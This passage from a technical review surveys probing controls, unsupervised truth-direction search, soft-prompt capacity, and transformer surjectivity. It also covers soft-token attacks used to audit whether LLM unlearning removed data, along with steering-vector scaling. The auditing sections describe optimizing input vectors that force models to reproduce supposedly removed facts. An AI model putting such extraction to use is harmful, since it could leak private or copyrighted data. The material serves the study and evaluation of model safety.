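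Voita and Titov measure ease of extraction directly, by counting the bits needed to communicate the labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. In their online code, the sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without a probe, using log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per tag. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next portion. A tag to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on 0.2% of the data, then on 0.4%, and so on until the receiver has every label. If the activations are simply related to the labels, the probe soon predicts well and the remaining labels take few bits.

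A second method, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain, and a weight that doesn't need to be precise takes few bits. Training minimizes the total bits for the weights and labels, which also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
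|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |

These lengths are for the variational code, and the online code gives similar ones. On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code for the random tags is over 60% longer. A probe has to store the random tag for each word separately, while real tags follow patterns that a small probe can capture. On layer 1, the probe for real tags shrank from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to layers of 55 and 35, while the one for random tags kept 272 and 260. Across ten probe settings on layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

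Code length still has to be compared with a control, because it depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data. A figure of 163 kilobits is hard to interpret without knowing that random tags take 267. The gap can also be much smaller than in the table. For labelling named entities from the first layer, the code took 27 kilobits with trained ELMo and 34 when the layers above the word vectors were randomized.

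### Searching for truth without labels

Some searches use no labels at all. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, looks for a direction that represents what a model takes to be true, without relying on human judgments of truth. The researcher writes each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Normalizing the "Yes" and "No" activations separately removes the average difference between the two endings. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability p, and training minimizes the sum over all questions of

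[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second penalizes the trivial solution of giving both a probability of one half. The hope was that few features besides truth would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve zero loss. For example, suppose p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can express such a solution or that training would find it. But in 4,096 dimensions, the separability of arbitrary labels implies that a linear probe can usually get arbitrarily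 close to zero loss for any labelling of up to about 2,000 questions, as long as both answers occur. The loss therefore can't distinguish truth from other yes-or-no properties, and what the search finds depends on which solutions training reaches most easily.

To see which ones it reaches, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. In one experiment, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, read film reviews that the probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods that ignore logical consistency altogether, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also found the inserted words. When the prompt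 instead included the opinion of a character named Alice, the methods predicted her opinion and not the sentiment of the review. (The probe may only have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer, as the paper acknowledges.)

A subtler version of the experiment had no inserted word to detect. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. Supervised probes worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answers were available in the activations, but the unsupervised objective failed to select them. Held-out prompts wouldn't reveal this failure, because they contain the same distraction.

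Later work has tried to improve the search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) clusters the activations and uses the clusters in normalization to remove prominent distracting features before running CCS. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) argues for a relative definition of consistency, which turns the search into an eigenvalue problem that can return several directions. Its method reproduced an earlier finding that truth shares a subspace with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that most methods it tested still pick up the most salient feature, such as political leaning or toxicity, even when the prompt specifies a different one.

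### Matching the control to the shortcut

Word-level control tasks remain in use. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built one for part-of-speech tags in six languages and found positive selectivity in every layer of seven models for all the languages except Igbo. They couldn't use the same method for classifying news articles by topic, because each label applies to a whole text, and texts don't recur as words do. Instead, they compared their topic probes with probes on an untrained network.

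Researchers can also build a control around anything else that recurs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 25 tasks. They took the activation at each token of the reasoning and patched it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label and tested it on unseen questions.

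Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to check for this. The origin control gives each position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for each word. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between an activation and its outcome. They report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random recovering activation above a random failed one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

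| Average over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Position alone therefore accounts for little of the real score. Within-position selectivity was positive for every task and model, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the real AUROC was 0.524. One weakness is that the control probes reused the penalty on large weights that had worked best for the real labels. Tuning it separately for the controls might have raised their scores somewhat.

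The within-position control rules out only position as a shortcut. Shuffling labels between questions also breaks any link between the label and the token being written, or between the label and how easy the question is. If activations recover the answer more often at numerals or on easy questions, a probe could exploit that and still show high selectivity. Ruling out these explanations would take controls that shuffle labels only among activations with the same token, or only within the same question.

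A probe can be accurate without identifying the direction along which the two classes differ, because some of its weights may only cancel noise. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared each probe's weight vector with its activation pattern, which describes how activations vary with the probe's output. The pattern nearly matched the difference between the class means, but its median cosine with the weight vector was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees. They therefore built their steering directions from class means instead of from the probes.

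## Can an optimized input vector make a model say almost anything?

Unlike a probe, a soft prompt is fed in at the input and changes what the network writes, so a search over soft prompts can succeed by finding one that supplies the answer itself. Companies sometimes have to remove private data or copyrighted text from a trained model, and one proposed way to check that it is gone is to search for input vectors that bring it back. This check works only if the search fails on models that never contained the text.

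### How much text fits into one vector?

Training a soft prompt adjusts only the extra input vectors and leaves the model frozen. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the quantity to minimize as

ℓ(p) = average over examples (x, y) of loss(M(p + x), y).

M is the model, x an input text and y the desired output. The plus sign joins the trained vectors p and the vectors of x into one sequence. The loss is low when M gives y a high probability. A soft prompt for a task such as classifying film reviews is trained on many examples. A single example is enough to train one that produces a particular text, and y is then that text.

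A trained vector can carry far more information than a word. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so choosing one of them conveys at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits. In the version with 8 billion parameters, an input vector consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, turn this into an upper limit on the length L of an arbitrary text that one vector can specify:

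L ≤ (dimensions × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size) = 65,536 / 17 ≈ 3,860 tokens.

Beyond that length there are more possible texts than possible vectors, so one vector can't produce every text.

Kuratov and colleagues tested how close real models come to the limit by training a separate vector for each text and placing it in front of the text. They counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, given the vector and the preceding tokens. The table shows the longest texts that passed.

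| Model | Published books | New fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The two columns are almost the same, even though the books were probably in the models' training data and the fan fiction appeared online after October 2024, too late to be included. The text doesn't have to make sense either. One vector was enough to make a model produce almost 800 tokens of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000.

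A vector can reproduce longer passages of ordinary prose than of random words because the model can predict many of the prose tokens without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues measured the vector's contribution as the fall in cross-entropy, which is the model's total surprise at the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, this contribution differed by less than 7% between the three kinds of text. Each model had a roughly fixed capacity, and the vector reproduced a text perfectly if the text's total surprise was below it. For texts above that capacity, the vector removed about the same amount of surprise and left the rest.

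The vector that encodes 1,568 tokens takes up about 25% more disk space than the text, so the result is less remarkable than it sounds. Still, an experimenter who adds a single vector to the input adds room for several pages of text. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens.

### Can one read what a trained vector means?

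Inspecting a soft prompt may not reveal whether it supplied the answer itself, because very different vectors can make a model produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for each of a set of 64-token texts, starting from different random values, on a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters. Two vectors for the same text were often no more similar than vectors for different texts, and their cosine similarity was almost never above 0.8. For every same-text pair the researchers examined, the straight line between the two vectors included points from which the model reproduced the text with errors.

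Another approach is to translate each trained vector into the nearest word, meaning the word whose own vector has the largest dot product with it. Khashabi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the result can be almost any text the experimenter likes. They used GPT-2 Large, an early model with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. To the usual loss they added a penalty on the distance between the soft prompt and the vectors of a chosen text:

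ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ × (squared distance from p to the chosen text, divided by its length).

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. The chosen texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of text. On average, the nearest words of the trained prompts overlapped with the chosen text by 94%, and accuracy on the task fell by less than 2% compared with an unrestricted prompt of the same length. With one prompt, the model classified news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. With another, the model rated film reviews, and the prompt's nearest words were a line of computer code.

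Prompts that resembled a correct description of the task did no better. Their accuracy fell by 1.6% on average, compared with 1.5% for the irrelevant texts. Accurate prompts made of only four vectors overlapped with the chosen text by less than 60%, whereas those with 14 or more matched it almost perfectly. Larger models lost less accuracy, with the loss on one task shrinking from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

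Khashabi and colleagues explain this by the shape of the input space. Each word is a single point, surrounded by a region of vectors that all have it as their nearest word. Moving a vector slightly within that region doesn't change its translation, but the model's many layers can turn the small change into a large difference in the output. The nearest words therefore leave out most of what the optimizer put into the vector. These experiments don't rule out better methods of translation.

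### Is there an input for every output?

Compression experiments can test only a limited number of texts. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask more generally whether a network can produce any specified output, given the right input. A function with this property is called surjective. The inputs and outputs in their theorems are vectors, not words.

Their central theorem covers the way current transformers wrap their layers. A layer first normalizes its input x, which brings it to a standard length, then applies some function f, and then adds the original x back:

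g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x.

This g is surjective for every continuous f, whatever the network has learned. In one dimension, this is because normalized inputs stay within a bounded range, so f adds only a bounded amount to x. As x goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, the sum does too, passing through every value in between.

In more dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point in place. To produce an output y, we need an input x such that x = y − f(LN(x)). Since f(LN(x)) is never longer than some number M, the right-hand side has length at most ‖y‖ + M. It therefore maps the ball of that radius into itself, and the point it leaves in place is the input we need. The same argument works for whole sequences of vectors. Chaining surjective functions gives another surjective function, so a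 full stack of these layers is also surjective.

| Building block | Result |
|---|---|
| Any continuous layer with normalization before it and the input added back | surjective |
| A stack of standard transformer blocks | surjective |
| Retention, a simple form of linear attention | surjective except for a negligible set of weights and outputs |
| Ordinary (softmax) attention by itself | not surjective for a substantial set of weights |
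| Two-layer MLP by itself | not surjective for a substantial set of weights |

The failures in the last two rows show that surjectivity depends largely on adding the input back. For example, a common type of MLP sets negative intermediate values to zero, so if all the weights leading to one output coordinate are positive, that coordinate cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Adding the input x to the output removes this minimum. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, even the function that returns its input unchanged is surjective, so surjectivity does not show that a network computes anything interesting.

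The theorem also gives each output position its own input vector. Jiang and Haghtalab used gradient descent to find these vectors for GPT-2, one position at a time, and succeeded for all 45 target texts. Twenty came from news articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2's training, and the other 25 were strings of up to 50 random words. Kuratov and colleagues got a single vector to control hundreds of positions, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

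When a model generates text step by step, its earlier outputs become part of its input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails in a simplified version of this process, where each output vector is used directly as the next input. A stack of layers can move a vector by only a limited distance, so two successive outputs can't be arbitrarily far apart. An actual language model first converts its output into a token and feeds back that token's vector, so the proof doesn't show that any particular text is unreachable.

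An existence theorem doesn't provide a way to find the input. The search might take an impractical amount of computation, and the input might have to be enormous or unlike anything the model normally receives. The theorems also don't cover prompts made of real words. In Llama 3.1, real tokens are 128,256 isolated points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the input that produces a given output usually lies between them.

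### Auditing whether a model has forgotten

Removing information from a trained model is called unlearning. Ideally, the result would be compared with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes such retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), it is hard to tell from these tests whether a model has forgotten something or only suppresses it under the conditions tested. Searching for soft prompts seems like a way to find out, because it tests the model much harder than ordinary questions do.

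Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether an optimized input vector can make a model say almost anything. Their audit added vectors to a question and optimized them until the model produced the known answer. If 3,000 training steps weren't enough, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. The score was the number of vectors needed, so unlearning counted as successful if the model needed more vectors afterward than before.

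The main test used TOFU, a collection of facts about invented writers. The original Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) could not have learned these facts. Chen and colleagues compared the original models with copies trained on the facts, and with further copies that had undergone one of seven unlearning methods. For example, one method trains the model to decline to answer, and another trains it to give the unwanted text a lower probability.

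| Average number of vectors needed | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Learned the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Learned and then unlearned them (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

No difference was statistically significant, and the lowest p-value for any pair was 0.509. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer in every model.

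A second test used a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. This model needed between 4.1 and 6.5 vectors on average, depending on the prompt format. Llama 3, which had not been modified in this way, needed 5.6.

The original models might still have been able to guess the facts, so Chen and colleagues also tested strings of random characters. They drew each character from the 94 visible ones on a standard keyboard, and gave the model only the trained vectors, with no question. With one vector, the model could produce over 150 characters, more than any text in TOFU, and with ten vectors it could produce over 400. The chance of guessing a particular string of 150 such characters is about 1 in 10²⁹⁶. Specifying it takes about 980 bits, or 1.5% of the bits in the vector. Some runs failed and had to start again from other random values, though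 never more than ten times for one string. The researchers stopped at these lengths because their computing resources were limited, so the figures are not upper limits.

The logic of the audit can be written as a ratio. How much a successful search should raise our confidence that the information remained depends on

P(success | the information remained) / P(success | the information was never there).

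In these experiments both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and a success leaves us about as uncertain as before. It also provides no evidence that the unlearning worked, and Chen and colleagues note that simple rewordings of the questions defeat many of these unlearning methods.

Unlike the trained vectors, a reworded question needn't contain the answer. The loss for a soft prompt includes the answer, and every training step transfers some of it into the vectors. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found the same problem in other evaluations, some of which add so much new information to the model that they may teach it the removed material again. They propose that tests add as little information as possible. Training a soft prompt on some of the removed facts and testing it on unrelated ones would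 come closer to this, since the training loss wouldn't include the answers to the test questions.

### Can the effort still be informative?

Even if the search always succeeds, it might succeed more easily when the model already contains the information. There is good theoretical reason to expect this, because in experiments by Kuratov and colleagues, a vector had to supply only what the model couldn't predict by itself. That is little more than a cue if the model has memorized the answer, but the whole text if it has never seen it. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) made a comparison of this general kind, though with different tests, and reported that the Harry Potter model consistently yielded more knowledge than a baseline.

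The audit by Chen and colleagues was designed to compare effort and found no difference, but it was not a sensitive test. The number of vectors could only double, starting from one, and individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 3 around averages of about 3. The reported p-value of 0.509 implies a standard error of about 0.7 vectors for that comparison, so a difference would have had to reach about 1.3 vectors to be significant. A single vector can hold longer texts than any in TOFU, so the number of vectors probably reflects how soon the optimizer happened to find a solution more than how much information the model lacked. The number of training steps, or the loss after a fixed number of steps, might reveal smaller differences.

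The number of vectors needed may depend on how accessible the information is. Three of the Harry Potter questions were outliers that required 16 vectors. Without them, the unlearned model needed an average of 1.6 vectors when the prompt was formatted as a chat, and 4.1 or 4.6 in the other two formats. Only in the chat format did the model reveal all the removed information in response to reworded questions. This is weak evidence, because it depends on leaving out questions after seeing the results. The effect of format also complicates comparisons between models, since the number of vectors changed while the weights stayed the same.

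The compression results are less encouraging, because Llama-3.1-8B reproduced equally long passages from books it had probably seen and from fan fiction it had not. The model may not have memorized the books, and the researchers tested too few lengths to detect a small advantage. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish vectors optimized for the original model from vectors optimized for the model that had learned the facts. It could separate the vectors it was trained on, which is unsurprising in so many dimensions, but its results on vectors from the unlearned models were inconclusive.

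A difference in effort is evidence of remaining knowledge only if the two models are otherwise equally easy to control. Models of similar size can differ widely in this. With one vector, Pythia-2.8B produced only 128 tokens of a book, while the smaller Llama-3.2-1B produced 512. Even the original Llama 2 isn't an ideal reference for the unlearned versions, because a model trained on TOFU also learns the style of the answers, which makes all of them easier to produce. A better reference would be a copy of Llama 2 trained only on the 90% of TOFU that the unlearning was supposed to leave intact. It would learn the style without the removed facts, and training it is feasible in an experiment of this size.

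## How does the effect grow with rank, norm and number of trained parameters?

A trained input vector can hold pages of text because the optimizer sets thousands of numbers freely. Researchers can restrict this by limiting the vector's length (its norm), the number of directions it may combine (the rank) or the number of parameters they train. For small changes, they can use geometry to predict how much each restriction reduces the effect.

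### What does the gradient predict?

Let m(h) be the quantity that the researcher wants to change, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", as a function of the activation h. Its gradient g is a vector whose entries give the rate at which m changes with each coordinate of h. For a short vector v,

m(h + v) ≈ m(h) + g·v.

A vector of norm ε has the largest dot product with g when it points along g, so the largest possible change in m is ε‖g‖. The squared components of g along any d perpendicular axes add up to ‖g‖², so the squared component along a random direction averages ‖g‖²/d. A random vector of norm ε therefore changes m by about ε‖g‖/√d, and it is as likely to lower m as to raise it.

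Suppose the optimizer may only use vectors from a random subspace of rank k. The subspace captures about k/d of the squared length of g, and the best vector in it changes m by about ε‖g‖√(k/d). With d = 4,096, this gives:

| Rank of the random subspace | Best effect, as a share of ε‖g‖ |
|---|---|
| 1 (a random vector) | 1/64 |
| 16 | 1/16 |
| 64 | 1/8 |
| 1,024 | 1/2 |
| 4,096 (no restriction) | 1 |

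Doubling the norm doubles the effect, and so does quadrupling the rank. An optimized vector has 64 times the effect of a random one of equal norm wherever m has a nonzero gradient g, whether or not the direction of g represents anything. The search through Gaussian noise produced the same factor, for the same reason.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a version of this rule for the smallest change that makes a classifier switch its answer. The smallest such change within a random subspace of rank k is about √(d/k) times as long as the smallest in the full space, so restricting the search to 1% of the dimensions makes the required vector only ten times longer. For linear classifiers, the rule holds up to constants, which are close to 1 once k reaches a few hundred.

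For other classifiers, their proof requires the boundary between two answers to be nearly flat, as measured by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. With d = 4,096 and k = 64, this radius must be at least 320 times the distance from the activation to the boundary. For a single random direction, the factor is over 20,000, because the boundary is much further away in that direction and has more room to bend away. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and their estimates were accurate for the image classifiers of the time.

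### When is a vector too long for the approximation?

The gradient at h describes the effect only near h. The next term in the approximation grows with the square of the norm ε, so it can dominate for long vectors. An optimizer recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can take this curvature into account and may achieve an effect larger than ε‖g‖.

In current language models, the gradient at h can underestimate the effect of a longer vector, because small changes to h can have little effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, took activations from an early layer of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated each activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, then measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect, and the response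 rose only at larger angles.

The directions also differed in sensitivity by a factor of up to about 70, measured by the change in the model's output probabilities. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then compared single directions with mixtures of two. If the network responded linearly, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would need the same push as either one alone. For differences between class means, such as "He ran home" minus "She ran home", the mixture needed a larger push. Random directions showed no such pattern. The fitted exponent for the class-mean differences was about 2.3 (2 would mean a linear response), which corresponds to a push only about 5% larger, so the departure from linearity is systematic but small.

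An absolute norm is hard to interpret without knowing the layer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on 72 cases in which every layer tested received a correction of the same norm, pointing towards the activation from a clean run. The correction improved the output margin by 0.023 at layer 40 and by 0.465 at layer 54, a twentyfold difference. It was half as long as the full difference between the activations at layer 40, and a smaller fraction of that difference at every other layer tested, including layer 54. Dividing the norm by this natural difference is therefore necessary for judging whether an edit is realistic, but it doesn't make layers equivalent.

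The direction also matters, because a vector of ordinary length may point where activations hardly vary. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that made a model imitate a copy of itself improved by reinforcement learning. Only 1–2% of the vectors' squared length lay along the tenth of the axes where activations vary most, compared with an expected 10% for a random vector. Such a vector can push an activation far outside its usual range along v while adding little to the activation's total length.

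A useful report gives the norm at least in units of the median distance between activations for ordinary inputs at the same layer and in units of the standard deviation of activations along v. The overlong steering vectors that Shih and colleagues measured would stand out in the first unit.

The comparison vectors need the same treatment. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), each random replacement has the same norm as the activation it replaces. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a stricter baseline, the average difference between randomly paired activations, which keeps the correlations of real activations and lacks only the shared concept.

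### Why does one vector do less for many prompts?

So far, the optimizer had one activation to change. A steering vector usually has to work on many prompts, each with its own gradient. If n gradients have equal length, the best shared vector points along their average. If they are also perpendicular to one another, the average is only 1/√n as long as each gradient, so a vector shared by 100 prompts has a tenth of the effect on each that a separate vector of the same norm would have. If the average cosine between the gradients is ρ, this fraction falls towards √ρ instead of zero as the number of prompts grows.

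Cai and colleagues measured this cosine between the gradients from individual tokens and found that it was about 0.019 in the lower and middle layers and 0.14 near the output. By the formula, a shared vector should then have 14% of the ideal effect in the lower and middle layers and 37% near the output. In their experiments, however, fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers and worst near the output.

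A vector added early passes through many later layers, which can turn it into different changes for different inputs. Near the output, few layers remain to do this. Cai and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the vector's strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + σ(a·h) b,

where the vectors a and b are trainable and σ turns the dot product into a strength. This improved the results at all four late layers they tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement, so the additional parameters alone can't explain it.

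Raising the rank also helps accommodate different prompts, if the edit can use a different vector from the subspace for each prompt. With n perpendicular gradients, a searched subspace of rank k can contain k of them exactly, and the typical effect is √(k/n) of the ideal. For 100 prompts and rank 64, this is 0.8, compared with 0.125 for a random subspace. On new prompts with unrelated gradients, the searched subspace does no better than the random one.

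### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured a similar trade-off with no limit on the norm. Each experiment started from a context of random tokens and a target of random tokens. Gradient descent then looked for changes to the first activations in the context that made the model predict the target exactly. The eight models, with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, were small even then. The results fitted

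t_max = κfa/n.

- t_max is the target length, in tokens, at which half of the searches succeed.
- a is the number of tokens whose activations the search may change.
- f is the fraction of the dimensions that it may change in each of them.
- n is the number of different context–target pairs that the same change has to serve.
- κ is a constant for each model, the number of target tokens that one whole activation can control.

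Fort explained κ with the same count of bits that limits how much text one vector can specify: at most dp / log₂ V tokens, for d numbers of p bits each and a vocabulary of size V. If controlling one output bit takes χ input bits, then

κ = dp / (χ log₂ V).

Pythia-70M has d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,304. One activation contains 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and each target token takes 15.6 bits. With χ = 1, one activation would control about 524 tokens. The measured number was 24.2 tokens, so χ = 524/24.2 = 21.7. If the search can use only half the dimensions and must work for four pairs, the law predicts 24.2 × 0.5/4, or about three tokens per pair.

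| Model | d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Fort puts χ at roughly 16 to 25 overall, but that range fits the Pythia models better than the others. Among the three models with 2,048 dimensions, κ varies threefold. The value of χ may also depend on the optimizer, which normally ran for only 300 steps. Kuratov and colleagues later encoded 792 tokens of random words in one vector for Llama-3.1-8B, which would imply a χ of about 5, although random words contain fewer bits than random tokens.

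The law divides by n because one vector's bits have to specify the targets for all n prompts when those targets are unrelated. With eight prompt-target pairs, a vector in Pythia-70M can control only about three tokens per pair. This reasoning doesn't apply when every prompt has the same target, because a vector that produces "Paris" on one prompt can produce it on all of them.

When answers are short, one optimized direction could control them on many prompts, even if the targets differ. For Pythia-70M, 8,192/21.7 is about 378 bits, enough in principle to fix 378 arbitrary yes-or-no answers. With d = 4,096 and χ = 20, it is about 3,300 bits. Fort tested no more than eight pairs at a time, so these numbers are extrapolations, but they suggest that success on a few hundred training prompts is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

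### How much can a few trained parameters do?

Since 2025, several teams have trained small numbers of parameters to improve mathematical reasoning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one trainable vector to the residual stream at every layer and froze everything else. Their models attempted each problem several times, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. They compared this with training all the weights and with LoRA, which adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each weight matrix it adapts. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

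| Model | Before | Vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

Sinii and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models already had the reasoning skills. They say this interpretation assumes that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, but that assumption is what is in dispute. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a special box. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) later found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that the last layer's vector acts mainly on the first word of the solution, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely.

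Trained biases can also produce skills that a network never had. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied networks of the form

y = A φ(Bx + b),

where A and B are random and frozen, φ sets negative values to zero, and training changes only the biases b. They proved that a wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. A huge random layer almost certainly contains, by chance, a group of units that closely resembles the desired network. Strongly negative biases switch off all the others. The proof needs absurdly wide layers, but the experiment did not. With 32,000 trained biases, one random network learned seven image-classification tasks, using a different set of biases for each. Only on one was it significantly worse than a network of the same shape with about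 25 million trained parameters.

The vectors for Llama-3.1-8B contain 32 × 4,096 ≈ 131,000 numbers, four times as many as those biases. Training few parameters relative to the model's size therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The theorem doesn't apply directly to steering vectors, though, because a vector added to the residual stream shifts the inputs of all the hidden units in the next layer but has too few numbers to set each unit's bias independently.

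With far fewer parameters, the argument for existing ability becomes stronger. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W, and the P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5-Instruct models.

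| Parameters trained, 3B model | Accuracy | Parameters trained, 7B model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.7% | none | 40.3% |
| 16 | 37.1% | 13 | 50.1% |
| 252 | 45.0% | 196 | 53.2% |
| 8,064 | 45.2% | 6,272 | 53.8% |
| 129,024 | 46.9% | 100,352 | 54.6% |
| all 3.1 billion | 48.0% | all 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Thirteen parameters give the larger model about two thirds of the gain from full training, while sixteen give the smaller model less than a third. On GSM8K alone, the larger model reached about 91% with 13 parameters. The gain is unclear because the starting accuracy is 76% in the paper's text but 88.2% in its results table. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the required knowledge is already in the model and that training changes only the style, for instance by making solutions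 longer. They also mention that Qwen may already have been trained on similar problems.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, too few to store the answers to thousands of problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a bound that makes this precise. If one can describe an update in C bits and its accuracy on m training problems is known, its true accuracy is, with high probability, lower by at most about

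√(C ln 2 / 2m),

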